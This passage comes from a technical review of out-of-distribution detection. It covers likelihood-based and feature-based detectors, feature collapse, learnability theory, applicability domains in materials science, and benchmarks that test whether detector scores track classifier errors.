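| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CelebA, SVHN | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, FashionMNIST |
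|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.582 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.446 | 0.183 | 0.964 | 0.087 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.574 | 0.991 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.949 | 0.608 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity λ alone | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the repairs help a model trained on photographs detect images of house numbers. But the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction do badly at detecting images of clothing with a model trained on handwritten digits, where the raw likelihood already worked. An engineer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs to expect can't tell whether such a correction will help or harm.

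SPEM does well on all ten pairs that Kim and Yoon tested, but the similarity λ alone does at least as well on nine of them. They don't claim that SPEM beats λ. They also tried a version that discards the image and gives the flow only noise, with a standard deviation proportional to 1 − λ, and the results were about the same. In that version, the flow only turns the size of the noise into a score, and the detection comes from nearest-neighbour similarity in a network's feature space. Kim and Yoon conclude that the order of the likelihoods depends more on entropy than on meaning.

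They argue that the flow still contributes when the similarity is less informative. To test this, they replaced λ with random numbers that had an AUROC of about 0.76, and SPEM raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82. But the flow in that test was trained on house numbers, and its raw likelihood had an AUROC above 0.99 on the same three pairs. Adding noise according to the weak similarity score therefore made detection much worse than using the likelihood alone.

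Some newer methods don't rely on a single likelihood. In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) use a model built from many small distributions over different groups of variables. For each distribution, they compare the average likelihood on a batch of new inputs with its expected value. They report better detection than likelihood and typicality tests on tabular data and handwritten digits, and the method can show which variables have shifted. Like the typicality test, it judges batches rather than individual inputs.

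### When a better model detects worse

Li and colleagues show that, even in one dimension, a model can fit the training data better without being a better detector. This should not happen if likelihood measures familiarity. In their example, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The detector uses the likelihood under a third Gaussian with the same standard deviation and mean μ.

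With μ = 0, the model matches the familiar data exactly and its AUROC is 0.855. With μ = −3, it describes the familiar data very badly, but its AUROC rises to 0.921, almost the maximum for this problem. The correct model gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, so it ranks them as equally suspicious even though 2 is more likely to be unfamiliar. Moving the mean to the left makes the likelihood fall steadily from left to right, which is the correct order because the unfamiliar inputs lie to the right, but choosing this μ requires knowing where they lie.

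Li and colleagues found similar conflicts in real models. They trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors. As the fit improved, the AUROC rose at first and then fell.

They also tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It learns to remove noise from images, and its average error gives an approximate bound on the likelihood. This error worked reasonably well as a detector score on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. The generator often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, although it had never trained on that dataset. The paradox therefore remains even in a model that generates high-quality images.

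The most important result for distance methods comes from Li and colleagues, who fitted the density model behind Mahalanobis distance to the learned ImageNet features of a ResNet-50. They then moved the model's covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which does not reflect how the features vary. Each step worsened the fit to the familiar data but raised the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD, a set of new object classes.

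One reason may be that Mahalanobis distance amplifies noise in the low-variance features, while the identity matrix does not. The experiment covers one convolutional network and one OOD dataset. The size and direction of the effect could differ on another network, as Mahalanobis distance's ranking differed between networks in Yahiaoui and colleagues' comparison.

### Densities fitted on features

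The coordinate argument applies to any density on features. Multiplying a feature by a constant, or mixing features linearly, changes every density by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs by density stays the same. Nonlinear changes, such as taking a logarithm or dividing each feature vector by its length, can alter the ranking. Kernel densities on descriptors are also affected, so using the logarithm of altitude instead of altitude can change which states look dense.

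Typical sets matter more when there are more features. If the features follow a Gaussian in *d* dimensions, the log density is *d*/2 nats higher at the mean than at a typical input, a difference of √(*d*/2) standard deviations. For the six parameters of the landing cone, this is 3 nats, or 1.7 standard deviations, so the mean isn't very unusual. For the 512 features of a ResNet-18, it is 256 nats, or 16 standard deviations, yet a Mahalanobis detector would still give an input at the mean the lowest possible score. Tabular data usually have far fewer dimensions than images, and in a 2026 paper Kim, Phee and Yoon set out to explain why the paradox rarely appears in such data.

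The entropy identity also holds in feature space, so unfamiliar inputs whose features fall in a small, dense region will have a high likelihood, however well the density model fits. The explanations based on pixels apply less directly. A network that recognises objects discards much of the local detail that flows learn, so greying an image or simplifying its texture does not necessarily raise the density of its features. Experiments with Glow or PixelCNN cannot show whether it does, so engineers would have to test this on the network they use.

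Pixel densities depend on details that nobody wants to monitor, and fitting the density on features instead can also correct this. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half of the images show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed accounts for 0.05% of the data and each cat breed for 5%. A model that captures the breeds would assign a typical dog a likelihood 100 times lower than a typical cat's, although both are familiar. Features that distinguish only dogs from cats would remove this difference. But they would be the wrong choice for detecting a new breed, so engineers have to decide which differences matter before they fit the density.

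## Whether a classifier's features reveal unfamiliar inputs

When engineers fit a density or a distance to a classifier's learned features, they use features that training adjusted to separate the known classes. Training does not require those features to show whether an input belongs to any of these classes, so the network may discard details that would mark the input as unfamiliar.

Suppose a classifier tells cars from lorries using two measurements, *a* and *b*. Cars have *a* near −2, lorries have *a* near 2, and *b* is close to 0 for both. Only *a* distinguishes them, so weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, shrinks the weight on *b* to zero. An input with *a* = 2 and *b* = 50 then gets the same output as an ordinary lorry. A detector that uses only this output will accept the input, even though *b* alone is enough to reject it.

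Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers have a fatal flaw, which no small change to their scores will fix. Distance scores measure how unusual the features are, and confidence scores measure how unsure the network is between the known classes, but neither measures the chance that an input came from a different distribution.

### Dogs that look like cats

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), then showed it dogs. In a plot of the two main directions in which the features vary, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

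A network with more classes needs more features, so they also tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD (new object classes), iNaturalist and Textures. They used two "oracles", which have access to OOD images that an operator would not have:

1. They trained a linear classifier to tell familiar features from OOD features, and measured its AUROC on held-out images. They treat its shortfall from 1 as error that no method using these features can avoid.
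2. They pooled the familiar and OOD features, found the main directions of variation, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. They attribute the improvement over ordinary Mahalanobis distance to the removal of irrelevant features.

Keeping only the best directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, this nearly closed the gap to the linear classifier. But the best directions differed for each OOD set. With the smaller transformer, the top 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse.

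An operator may be able to get some of this improvement without OOD images. Bolluyt and Comaniciu did so by keeping only the high-variance directions of the familiar features. Li and colleagues compared their oracle with relative Mahalanobis distance and with ViM, which combines features and outputs. On the transformers, these two methods were not much better than plain Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes worse.

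### Confidence about the wrong question

Scores based on the network's outputs have the same weakness, because the outputs depend on the same features. They also flag familiar images that are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several labelled objects, which lowers a network's confidence in any one label. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. The scores also failed to flag striped textures, on which the networks were as confident as on familiar images.

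Across 14 pretrained models and the three OOD sets, the FPR@95 averaged 66.5% for the highest class probability and over 60% for three other output-based scores. Random scores would give 95%, so these scores do better than chance but still accept most OOD images.

Adding OOD examples to the training set helped mainly when later OOD inputs resembled those examples. A ResNet-18 learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but often failed on hamsters and mice. In a different experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a broad set of outside images. This improved detection of most sets of new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%. A runway detector trained this way could fail in conditions it would otherwise have handled.

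### What a linear oracle can miss

The error left by the linear classifier, which Li and colleagues call irreducible, is irreducible only for detectors that use a linear score. Suppose a single feature has the value −2 for one known class, 2 for another, and 0 for OOD inputs. A linear score can only rise or fall as the feature increases, so it places OOD inputs between the two classes and its AUROC is 0.5. The distance to the nearest class mean separates known inputs from OOD inputs perfectly.

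The linear classifier beat every ordinary detector in the comparison of larger models, so it is a useful benchmark, but a more flexible classifier might make fewer errors. The dog experiment has a similar limitation. A ResNet-18 has 512 features and the plot shows only two directions, so the dogs might still differ from the cats in the other 510, even though Mahalanobis distance failed.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds directly to this argument and reports a similar gap. Across 19 settings covering three architectures and seven datasets, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted only to familiar data closed the gap.

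Some of these tests used scanned documents and networks retrained without one type of document. The detectors used 77 numbers that describe how a network's features respond when parts of it are switched off. When scientific documents were left out, the labelled classifier scored 0.959 and Mahalanobis distance on the same numbers scored 0.818. When memos were left out, the scores were 0.985 and 0.911. In these cases the network had kept the information needed to detect the new class, but familiar data alone were not enough to locate it.

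Balachandran also shows how a faulty benchmark can exaggerate the problem. An earlier test counted memos as OOD even though the network had trained on them and the detector's familiar data included them. The detector correctly treated the memos as familiar, so its AUROC was 0.326. After retraining without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

### Feature collapse in narrow training sets

A classifier's features may lose the most information when all the training images come from one kind of source, such as a satellite or a microscope. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) calls such data single-domain. The sensor and visual style are the same for every class, so they don't help the network tell the classes apart, and training does little to make the network represent them.

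As training continues, the features of each class also tend to contract towards their mean, an effect called neural collapse. The means of *C* classes span at most *C* − 1 dimensions, so almost all the remaining variation lies in that small subspace. The effective rank measures how many directions the features really use:

*r* = exp(−sum over *i* of *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction *i*. Four directions with equal variance give a rank of 4. If one of them has 97% of the variance and the others 1% each, the rank is about 1.2.

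A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but on six of eight single-domain datasets their effective rank was only 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of classes. The two exceptions were datasets of rock and rubbish photographs, which vary a great deal within each class. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the effective rank was 8.1.

Yang, Kar and colleagues prove a bound on how far apart the nearest-neighbour scores of familiar and OOD inputs can be. They assume that features have little length outside the class subspace, with an average squared length of at most τ². They also assume that within the subspace, familiar and OOD features differ by only a small amount ε. Then

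*W* ≤ *L*ε + 4*L*τ²,

where *L* is at most 1 and *W* is the average change needed to turn one set of scores into the other. With ε = 0.05, τ² = 0.01 and *L* = 1, *W* is at most 0.09.

This bound doesn't prove that detection fails, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If familiar scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, a shift of 0.05 is five standard deviations and would separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly. Dividing every feature by 1,000 would make the bound much smaller without changing the order.

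The argument about Mahalanobis distance has a similar gap. Its bound on the contribution from outside the subspace is about τ²/λ, where λ is a constant that engineers add to stabilise the covariance matrix. The bound is therefore small only if λ is much larger than τ². With τ² = 0.01, it is 0.01 if λ = 1, but 100 if λ = 0.0001.

Yang, Kar and colleagues describe their bounds as diagnostic and don't claim that every possible score must fail. Their measurements show that the features retain some signal. On the six collapsed datasets, OOD features had more length outside the class subspace than familiar ones in 28 of 30 data splits.

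Their training experiment is better evidence that collapse harms detection. They trained the classifier to also predict features from DINOv2, a large model pretrained on varied images without labels. They first removed the directions in those features that separate the classes, and they discarded DINOv2 after training. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 splits. For images from other domains, the average FPR@95 fell by 11.6 points with Mahalanobis distance and by 12.9 with nearest neighbours.

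A runway detector trained only on clear daylight images may have the same problem, since the air is clear in all of them. But fog also weakens the edges and markings that the detector uses to find the runway, so the detector's features might change anyway. These experiments used classifiers, so engineers would have to measure the effect on their own detector.

### Pretraining on varied images

Large-scale pretraining is the most common reply to the objection, because a network that has learned from many kinds of image has more features that could reveal an unfamiliar kind. The benefit depends heavily on the OOD inputs. In the single-domain tests, DINOv2's own features gave an FPR@95 of 1.09% for images from other domains but 81.21% for unseen classes from the same domain. A detector using these features would probably reject a street scene sent to a skin-lesion classifier, but might well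 accept an unfamiliar skin condition.

Engineers can also lose this advantage when they adapt a pretrained model. Yang, Kar and colleagues found that ordinary training on single-domain data gradually lowered the effective rank of a pretrained network, and that FPR@95 tended to rise.

Li and colleagues tested twelve models of different sizes on ImageNet-OOD. Even with the largest, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, their linear classifier had an AUROC below 0.95. That result alone is weak evidence that the whole approach is flawed, because the features clearly contain much of the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. The larger practical problem is that the best ordinary detector performed well below the linear classifier.

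Pretraining can also make the test easier by including the supposedly unfamiliar inputs. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and models pretrained on that collection were much better at detecting those images, with almost no change in accuracy on the known classes. An operator could get the same benefit, but only for kinds of input that were in the pretraining data.

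### Training that preserves distances

Another reply is to restrict training so that different inputs can't end up with the same features. Many networks use residual blocks, which add a correction *g*(*x*) to their input, so that *h*(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*). If engineers limit *g* so that its output never changes by more than *c* times the change in its input, with *c* below 1, then

(1 − *c*)‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖ ≤ (1 + *c*)‖*x* − *x*′‖.

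The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With *c* = 0.5, ten blocks preserve at least 0.5¹⁰ of the original distance, or about 0.1%. The bound also doesn't cover layers that shrink the image, and it applies to pixel distances, which Salehi and colleagues consider a poor guide to what an image shows.

### Scoring confidence and membership separately

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, use the features of a finished classifier differently. They split the feature vector *z* into a part that points along the weight vector *w* of the predicted class and a residual at right angles to it:

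*z*∥ = (*z*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*, and *z*⊥ = *z* − *z*∥.

The parallel part determines how strongly the network favours its answer. The residual does not affect the predicted class's own output, but familiar images of the same class tend to have residuals pointing in a similar direction. CORE measures the cosine similarity between a new input's residual and the average direction for the predicted class. It then puts this similarity and an energy score computed from the outputs on the same scale and adds them.

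Suppose the predicted class has the weights (2, 0, 0), a familiar input has the features (3, 1, 0) and an OOD input has (3, 0, 1). The class output is 6 for both. If the average residual for this class points along (0, 1, 0), its cosine with the input's residual is 1 for the familiar input and 0 for the OOD one.

The table gives the AUROC averaged over eight OOD sets. The first two networks trained on CIFAR-100 and the other three on ImageNet.

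| Score | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Residual only | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.882 |
| Both (CORE) | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |
| Best of 16 other methods | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.896 |

Combining the two scores worked better than using either one alone on every network, which shows that familiar data can reveal some of the signal that confidence misses. Even where CORE leads, it beats the best other method only slightly, but that method is different on each ImageNet network. CORE's consistency would be useful to an engineer who can't test every detector.

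CORE can't recover anything that training has removed from the features, and its average FPR@95 is still 59.2%. Yang, Kim and Bahk report that it weakens on classes very close to the known ones, whose residuals may point in the same direction. The right angle between the two parts doesn't by itself ensure that the scores fail almost independently, although they argue that it does. The measured correlation between the scores was 0.30 to 0.40 in two tests.

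### How the training recipe changes the ranking

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can have very different features. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different recipes, such as image alterations, longer schedules or adversarial training. The kind of OOD set accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of recipe and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either the recipe or the detector alone.

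SCALE, which also led on ImageNet-1K in Yahiaoui and colleagues' comparison, had the best average rank here (5.15 out of 21). But its results varied widely, and like ReAct it did best, or nearly so, on the standard network. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned such methods to the standard recipe. GRAM, which compares feature statistics from layers throughout the network, came second (6.54) and was more consistent.

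Higher accuracy did not reliably improve detection. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2% and to fall beyond it (rank correlations of 0.38 and −0.08). Some of the more accurate training recipes blend pairs of images, which compresses the features and increases the overlap between familiar and OOD inputs. The decline was small on average but pronounced for SCALE and ReAct. An engineer who retrains a network to improve its accuracy may therefore need to choose a different detector.

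### What learning theory allows

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar examples alone. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends a 2022 conference paper. They consider a set of possible pairs of distributions, one familiar and one OOD. An algorithm succeeds if, given enough familiar examples, its error comes close to the lowest achievable for every pair in the set.

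"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no algorithm succeeds across all possible pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution distributions, because the two may overlap. Even when overlap is ruled out, detectors based on fully connected networks can succeed only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but this helps little in practice, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which gives about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images.

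A smaller example shows why the lack of overlap between familiar and OOD inputs may not help. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, of which one is OOD and the rest are familiar and equally likely. After 1,000 examples, the training data contain at most about 0.1% of the familiar inputs. A detector that accepts only those will reject nearly everything familiar, while one that also accepts all the others will accept the OOD input.

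More examples would solve this case. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) therefore distinguish between uniform learning, where the same number of examples must be enough for every pair of distributions, and non-uniform learning, where the number may depend on the pair. They prove that even non-uniform learning is impossible if the only assumption is that the distributions don't overlap. If 10% of inputs are OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 9% for every non-overlapping pair, while accepting every input gives an error rate of 10%. Their proof also disproves a conjecture the 2022 paper made about when detection is learnable.

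Stronger assumptions make detection possible:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ between the two regions | Yes | If the familiar region has a bounded size |
| A familiar or OOD density that changes gradually | Yes | If the familiar region has a bounded size |
| A familiar region that is convex (no dents or gaps) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
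| A convex familiar region and a familiar density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

For the second row, if no OOD input can be within τ of a familiar one, the detector can safely accept everything within τ of a training example, and the accepted region grows as examples accumulate. This resembles nearest-neighbour detection with a known distance limit. For the last row, the detector accepts everything inside the convex hull of the training examples, a method chemists use. The hull never contains an OOD input if the familiar region is convex.

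These guarantees can require enormous amounts of data. Suppose the familiar region fills a cube whose sides are 10τ long. In *d* dimensions, the cube divides into (10√*d*)^*d* cells, each small enough for one example to cover completely. That is 216 million cells for the six parameters of the landing cone and more than 10¹²⁰⁰ for 512 features, although real features occupy only a small part of such a cube.

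The theorems apply to whatever space the detector works in. If a network gives some familiar and OOD images the same features, the two distributions overlap in feature space, even if the images are easy to tell apart. More training examples for the detector won't remove that overlap.

Fog doesn't fit the assumption that a gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs in either space, because air can go from clear to foggy in arbitrarily small steps. A detector can't learn from clear images alone how much fog makes an input unfamiliar.

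## How closely detector scores track error

An engineer deciding how much fog a runway detector can tolerate would like to set the limit where the detector's errors start to grow. An out-of-distribution score could show where that is if higher scores go with larger errors. Guérin and colleagues found that the monitors that were best at detecting unfamiliar images were not always the best at detecting errors. However, chemists have relied on a link between distance from the training data and error for more than twenty years.

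### Distance and error in chemistry and materials

In 2004 Robert Sheridan and colleagues reported that models of chemical activity made their best predictions for molecules that closely resembled a training molecule or had many training molecules nearby. The trend held for different kinds of model and descriptor, and seemed stronger in datasets where similar molecules had similar activities.

In 2008, Igor Tetko and colleagues compared six ways to measure how far a compound lies from a model, using twelve models that predict toxicity to a single-celled organism. The spread of an ensemble's predictions was best at separating small errors from large ones, ahead of measures based on distance between descriptors.

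Askanazi and Grinberg (2023), in *Distance-based Analysis of Machine Learning Prediction Reliability for Datasets in Materials Science*, tested the link on twelve small datasets. Seven came from materials science, and the others covered subjects such as bicycle hire and forest fires. Their score combines the distances *d*₁, …, *d*_N from a new point to all *N* training points:

*D* = 1 / (1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂ + … + 1/*d*_N).

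A point with four training points at distance 2 has *D* = 0.5. A point with one training point at distance 1 and three at distance 10 has *D* = 0.77, so it counts as less well sampled even though its nearest training point is closer.

Correlated descriptors distort the distances calculated from them. If two descriptors both mostly reflect atomic mass, a difference in mass counts twice. Askanazi and Grinberg therefore convert the descriptors into uncorrelated ones before measuring distance, and weight each by its importance to the model. This clearly improved the results on seven datasets, and on four of them it turned a weak or absent relationship between distance and error into a strong one. Most of the benefit came from removing the correlations.

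Askanazi and Grinberg then sorted the test points by *D* into groups of equal size. The average error rose with distance in 11 of the 12 datasets, smoothly in about half of them and with large fluctuations in the rest. The exception was the forest fires dataset. They suspect that its descriptors leave out whatever determines how much forest burns, so a point surrounded by training data is no easier to predict than an isolated one. The wet runway likewise passes a written envelope because the envelope leaves out the condition that matters.

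### What an average can hide

Even when average error rises with the detector score, a user can't infer much about the error of the next prediction from its score. Studies often treat three questions as one: whether error rises on average with the score, whether the score ranks individual inputs by error, and whether a threshold chosen on old data still works on new data.

Suppose a classifier answers 1,000 inputs, and an engineer sorts them into fifths by detector score.

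| Detector score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 192 | 8 | 4% |
| Second fifth | 190 | 10 | 5% |
| Middle fifth | 188 | 12 | 6% |
| Fourth fifth | 186 | 14 | 7% |
| Highest fifth | 184 | 16 | 8% |

The error rate rises at every step and doubles from the lowest-scoring fifth of inputs to the highest. The correlation between group number and error rate is exactly 1, but the correlation between group number and error for single inputs is 0.06. If the score can't order the inputs within a fifth, its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones is only 0.57. Rejecting the highest-scoring fifth would stop 16 of the 60 errors and lose 184 right answers, while rejecting a random fifth would stop about 12 errors.

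A threshold can also fail when the ranking is perfect. Suppose every right answer scores below 5 and every wrong one above 5, and then a new camera adds 3 to all the scores. The order stays the same, but a threshold of 5 now rejects every right answer that used to score above 2.

The average trend is still useful for deciding where to collect more data, as Askanazi and Grinberg recommend, because that doesn't require knowing which individual predictions are wrong. But a monitor that accepts or rejects one image at a time needs a good ranking and a stable threshold.

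### Single materials and groups of materials

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, measured both individual errors and errors averaged over groups, so their results show how large the effect of averaging is. They tested four types of model on each of four real-materials datasets and one synthetic dataset: random forests, and ensembles of neural networks, of support vector regressors and of linear regressions.

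Their score is a kernel density turned into a distance:

*d* = 1 − (density at the new material) / (highest density at any training material).

The score *d* is 0 where training materials are most crowded. Unlike a Gaussian, the kernel falls to exactly zero at a fixed distance, so *d* is 1 for any material beyond that distance from every training material. A material just past the cutoff therefore gets the same score as one much farther away.

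No agreed definition says when a material is in a model's domain, so Schultz and colleagues tried four:

- Chemists would consider the material similar to the training materials.
- The error of a single prediction is smaller than the average distance of the training values from their mean.
- The root-mean-square error of a group of predictions is smaller than the standard deviation of the training values.
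- The model's error bars for a group of predictions are more accurate than those of a model that always gives the same answer.

The two limits on prediction error are lenient. A model that always predicted the mean would have errors right at these limits, so "in domain" means only that the model is more accurate than always predicting the mean.

Schultz and colleagues held out some materials at random, as well as whole clusters of similar materials, to get test materials at many distances. They sorted all the held-out predictions by *d* into ten groups of about equal size. The table gives the results for random forests. For an uninformative score, the area under the precision-recall curve equals the share that is in domain.

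| Dataset | Single predictions in domain | Area, single predictions | Groups in domain | Area, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion in metals | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Irradiated steel | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic data | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Steel strength | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Superconductors | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

A single cutoff on *d* separated the groups perfectly in 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. For single predictions, the area was always above the uninformative level, but the margin ranged from 0.08 to 0.48. Schultz and colleagues point out that single errors are partly due to chance, since a poor model sometimes predicts close to the right value.

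They also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at the best cutoff. For single predictions it is above 0.7 in 18 of 20 cases, but this overstates how well the detector works. In seven of the 20, recall is 1.00 and precision equals the share of predictions that are in domain, to two decimal places, so accepting every material would give the same result. For steel strength with a random forest, that share is 0.64, and accepting everything gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.64 × 1 / (0.64 + 1) = 0.78, the same as the score they report.

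On Schultz and colleagues' synthetic data, distance could identify predictions that were better than a guess, but it couldn't pick out the very accurate ones. When they lowered the error limit for a good prediction from 1 to 0.25 of the average deviation, precision rose from 0.93 to 0.97 and recall fell from 0.86 to 0.73. At a limit of 0.01, precision dropped to 0.19.

The perfect separation of groups also needs some caution. Schultz and colleagues chose each cutoff to fit the same ten groups on which they scored it, and they warn that this can overfit. A few bad predictions can also decide a group's label. If 95 predictions in a group of 100 have errors of 0.3 standard deviations and five have errors of 5, the root-mean-square error is

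√(0.95 × 0.3² + 0.05 × 5²) = 1.16 standard deviations.

The whole group is then out of domain, although 95% of its predictions are good.

Results for the other two definitions were less consistent. Distance separated chemically similar materials from dissimilar ones almost perfectly for the two steel datasets, but not for diffusion in metals. For diffusion, a user who wanted 95% of accepted materials to be suitable would have to reject 80% of the suitable ones. For the accuracy of error bars, the cutoff was perfect in nine of 20 combinations, but the score did worse than an uninformative one in two.

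### Labels for 33 material properties

*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions* (Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to random forests for 33 properties, from concrete strength to the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. Each model labels a new material as in or out of domain twice, once for prediction error and once for the quality of the model's error bars. The labels for prediction error were over 80% accurate for 30 properties and over 90% accurate for 20. The labels for error-bar quality were over 80% accurate for 25 properties and over 90% accurate for 12.

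These are good results for an automatic procedure, but accuracy depends on how common each label is. In the tests by Schultz and colleagues, the more common label covered 53% to 80% of the groups for prediction error and 53% to 100% for error-bar quality, depending on the dataset and model. Giving every group the more common label, without using a detector, would therefore have been up to 80% accurate for prediction error and sometimes over 90% accurate for error-bar quality. The shares may differ for the 33 properties, but the 20 properties with accuracy above 90% for prediction error are the strongest evidence that detector scores track error.

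The same models also estimate the size of their errors from the spread between the trees of each forest. Jacobs and colleagues rescaled this spread with a straight line fitted on held-out data, then plotted actual errors against predicted ones for groups of materials. Perfect error bars would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Rescaling raised the average slope over the 33 properties from 0.76 to 0.94 and lowered the average intercept from 0.09 to 0.01. These results are also averages, but the rescaled spread shows users roughly how large an error to expect, which a distance alone can't do.

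Jacobs and colleagues then searched about 19 million possible compositions for a fuel-cell catalyst. The domain check on predicted stability rejected roughly half of them. Of the approximately 1.35 million compositions with a predicted stability within the chosen limit, 517,000 (38%) were out of domain. The check rejected a larger share for thermal expansion, where the model had only 137 training examples. It accepted 177 of the 12,530 candidates remaining at that stage.

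Nobody has measured most of these compositions, so the search shows how much the check rejects but not how often those rejections are correct. A chemist with 19 million candidates can do without half of them, but a landing aid that rejected half of its inputs would be useless.

### Image classifiers under several kinds of shift

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran the corresponding test for images. They argue that research on OOD detection, misclassification, selective classification and uncertainty has a common aim, which is to stop a classifier's wrong answers, and that all four fields should use the same test. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers these conditions:

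- Ordinary test images come from the same source as the training images.
- Sub-class shifts introduce unseen varieties of a known class or images from new places, such as wildlife cameras at other locations.
- Corruptions apply 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five intensities.
- New-class shifts add near-OOD or far-OOD images from unknown classes.

They score each method by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all levels of coverage. Lower is better. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong, random ranking gives an AURC of about *e*, and perfect ranking gives

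*e* + (1 − *e*) ln(1 − *e*).

When half of the answers are wrong, even a perfect detector score has an AURC of 15%. A perfect score therefore looks poor on a test with many unknown classes, and AURC values are comparable only within the same test.

The table compares the highest class probability with Mahalanobis distance, both on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

| Test | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
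|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, unseen sub-classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 with house numbers as new classes | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| House numbers with some digits left out of training | 14.7% | 12.4% |
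| Wildlife cameras, new species | 26.7% | 36.0% |

Mahalanobis distance helps only in some of the tests with new classes. In every test where the labels still apply, it leaves more errors among the accepted images than the highest class probability does, and more than twice as many for unseen sub-classes. Jaeger and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider range of tests. The highest class probability, or its average over repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout, was best or close to best on every ordinary test and on nearly all shifts except new classes. None of the more elaborate methods they tested beat it across the whole range.

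AURC also depends on how accurate the classifier is, and this changes some earlier conclusions. ConfidNet, the second network that Corbière and colleagues trained to predict errors, ranked the errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 better than dropout did. But training with dropout made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, AURC was 6.7% for dropout and 7.3% for ConfidNet, so a user would have received fewer wrong answers with dropout, despite its weaker ranking.

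Some comparisons may have underrated the highest class probability because of rounding. When a network is very confident, many different probabilities may round to exactly 1, and their order is lost. At the usual 32-bit precision, this happened to 82% of the transformer's answers on CIFAR-10. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.86 at 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit. Jaeger and colleagues warn that the problem affects any study that uses this baseline with vision transformers.

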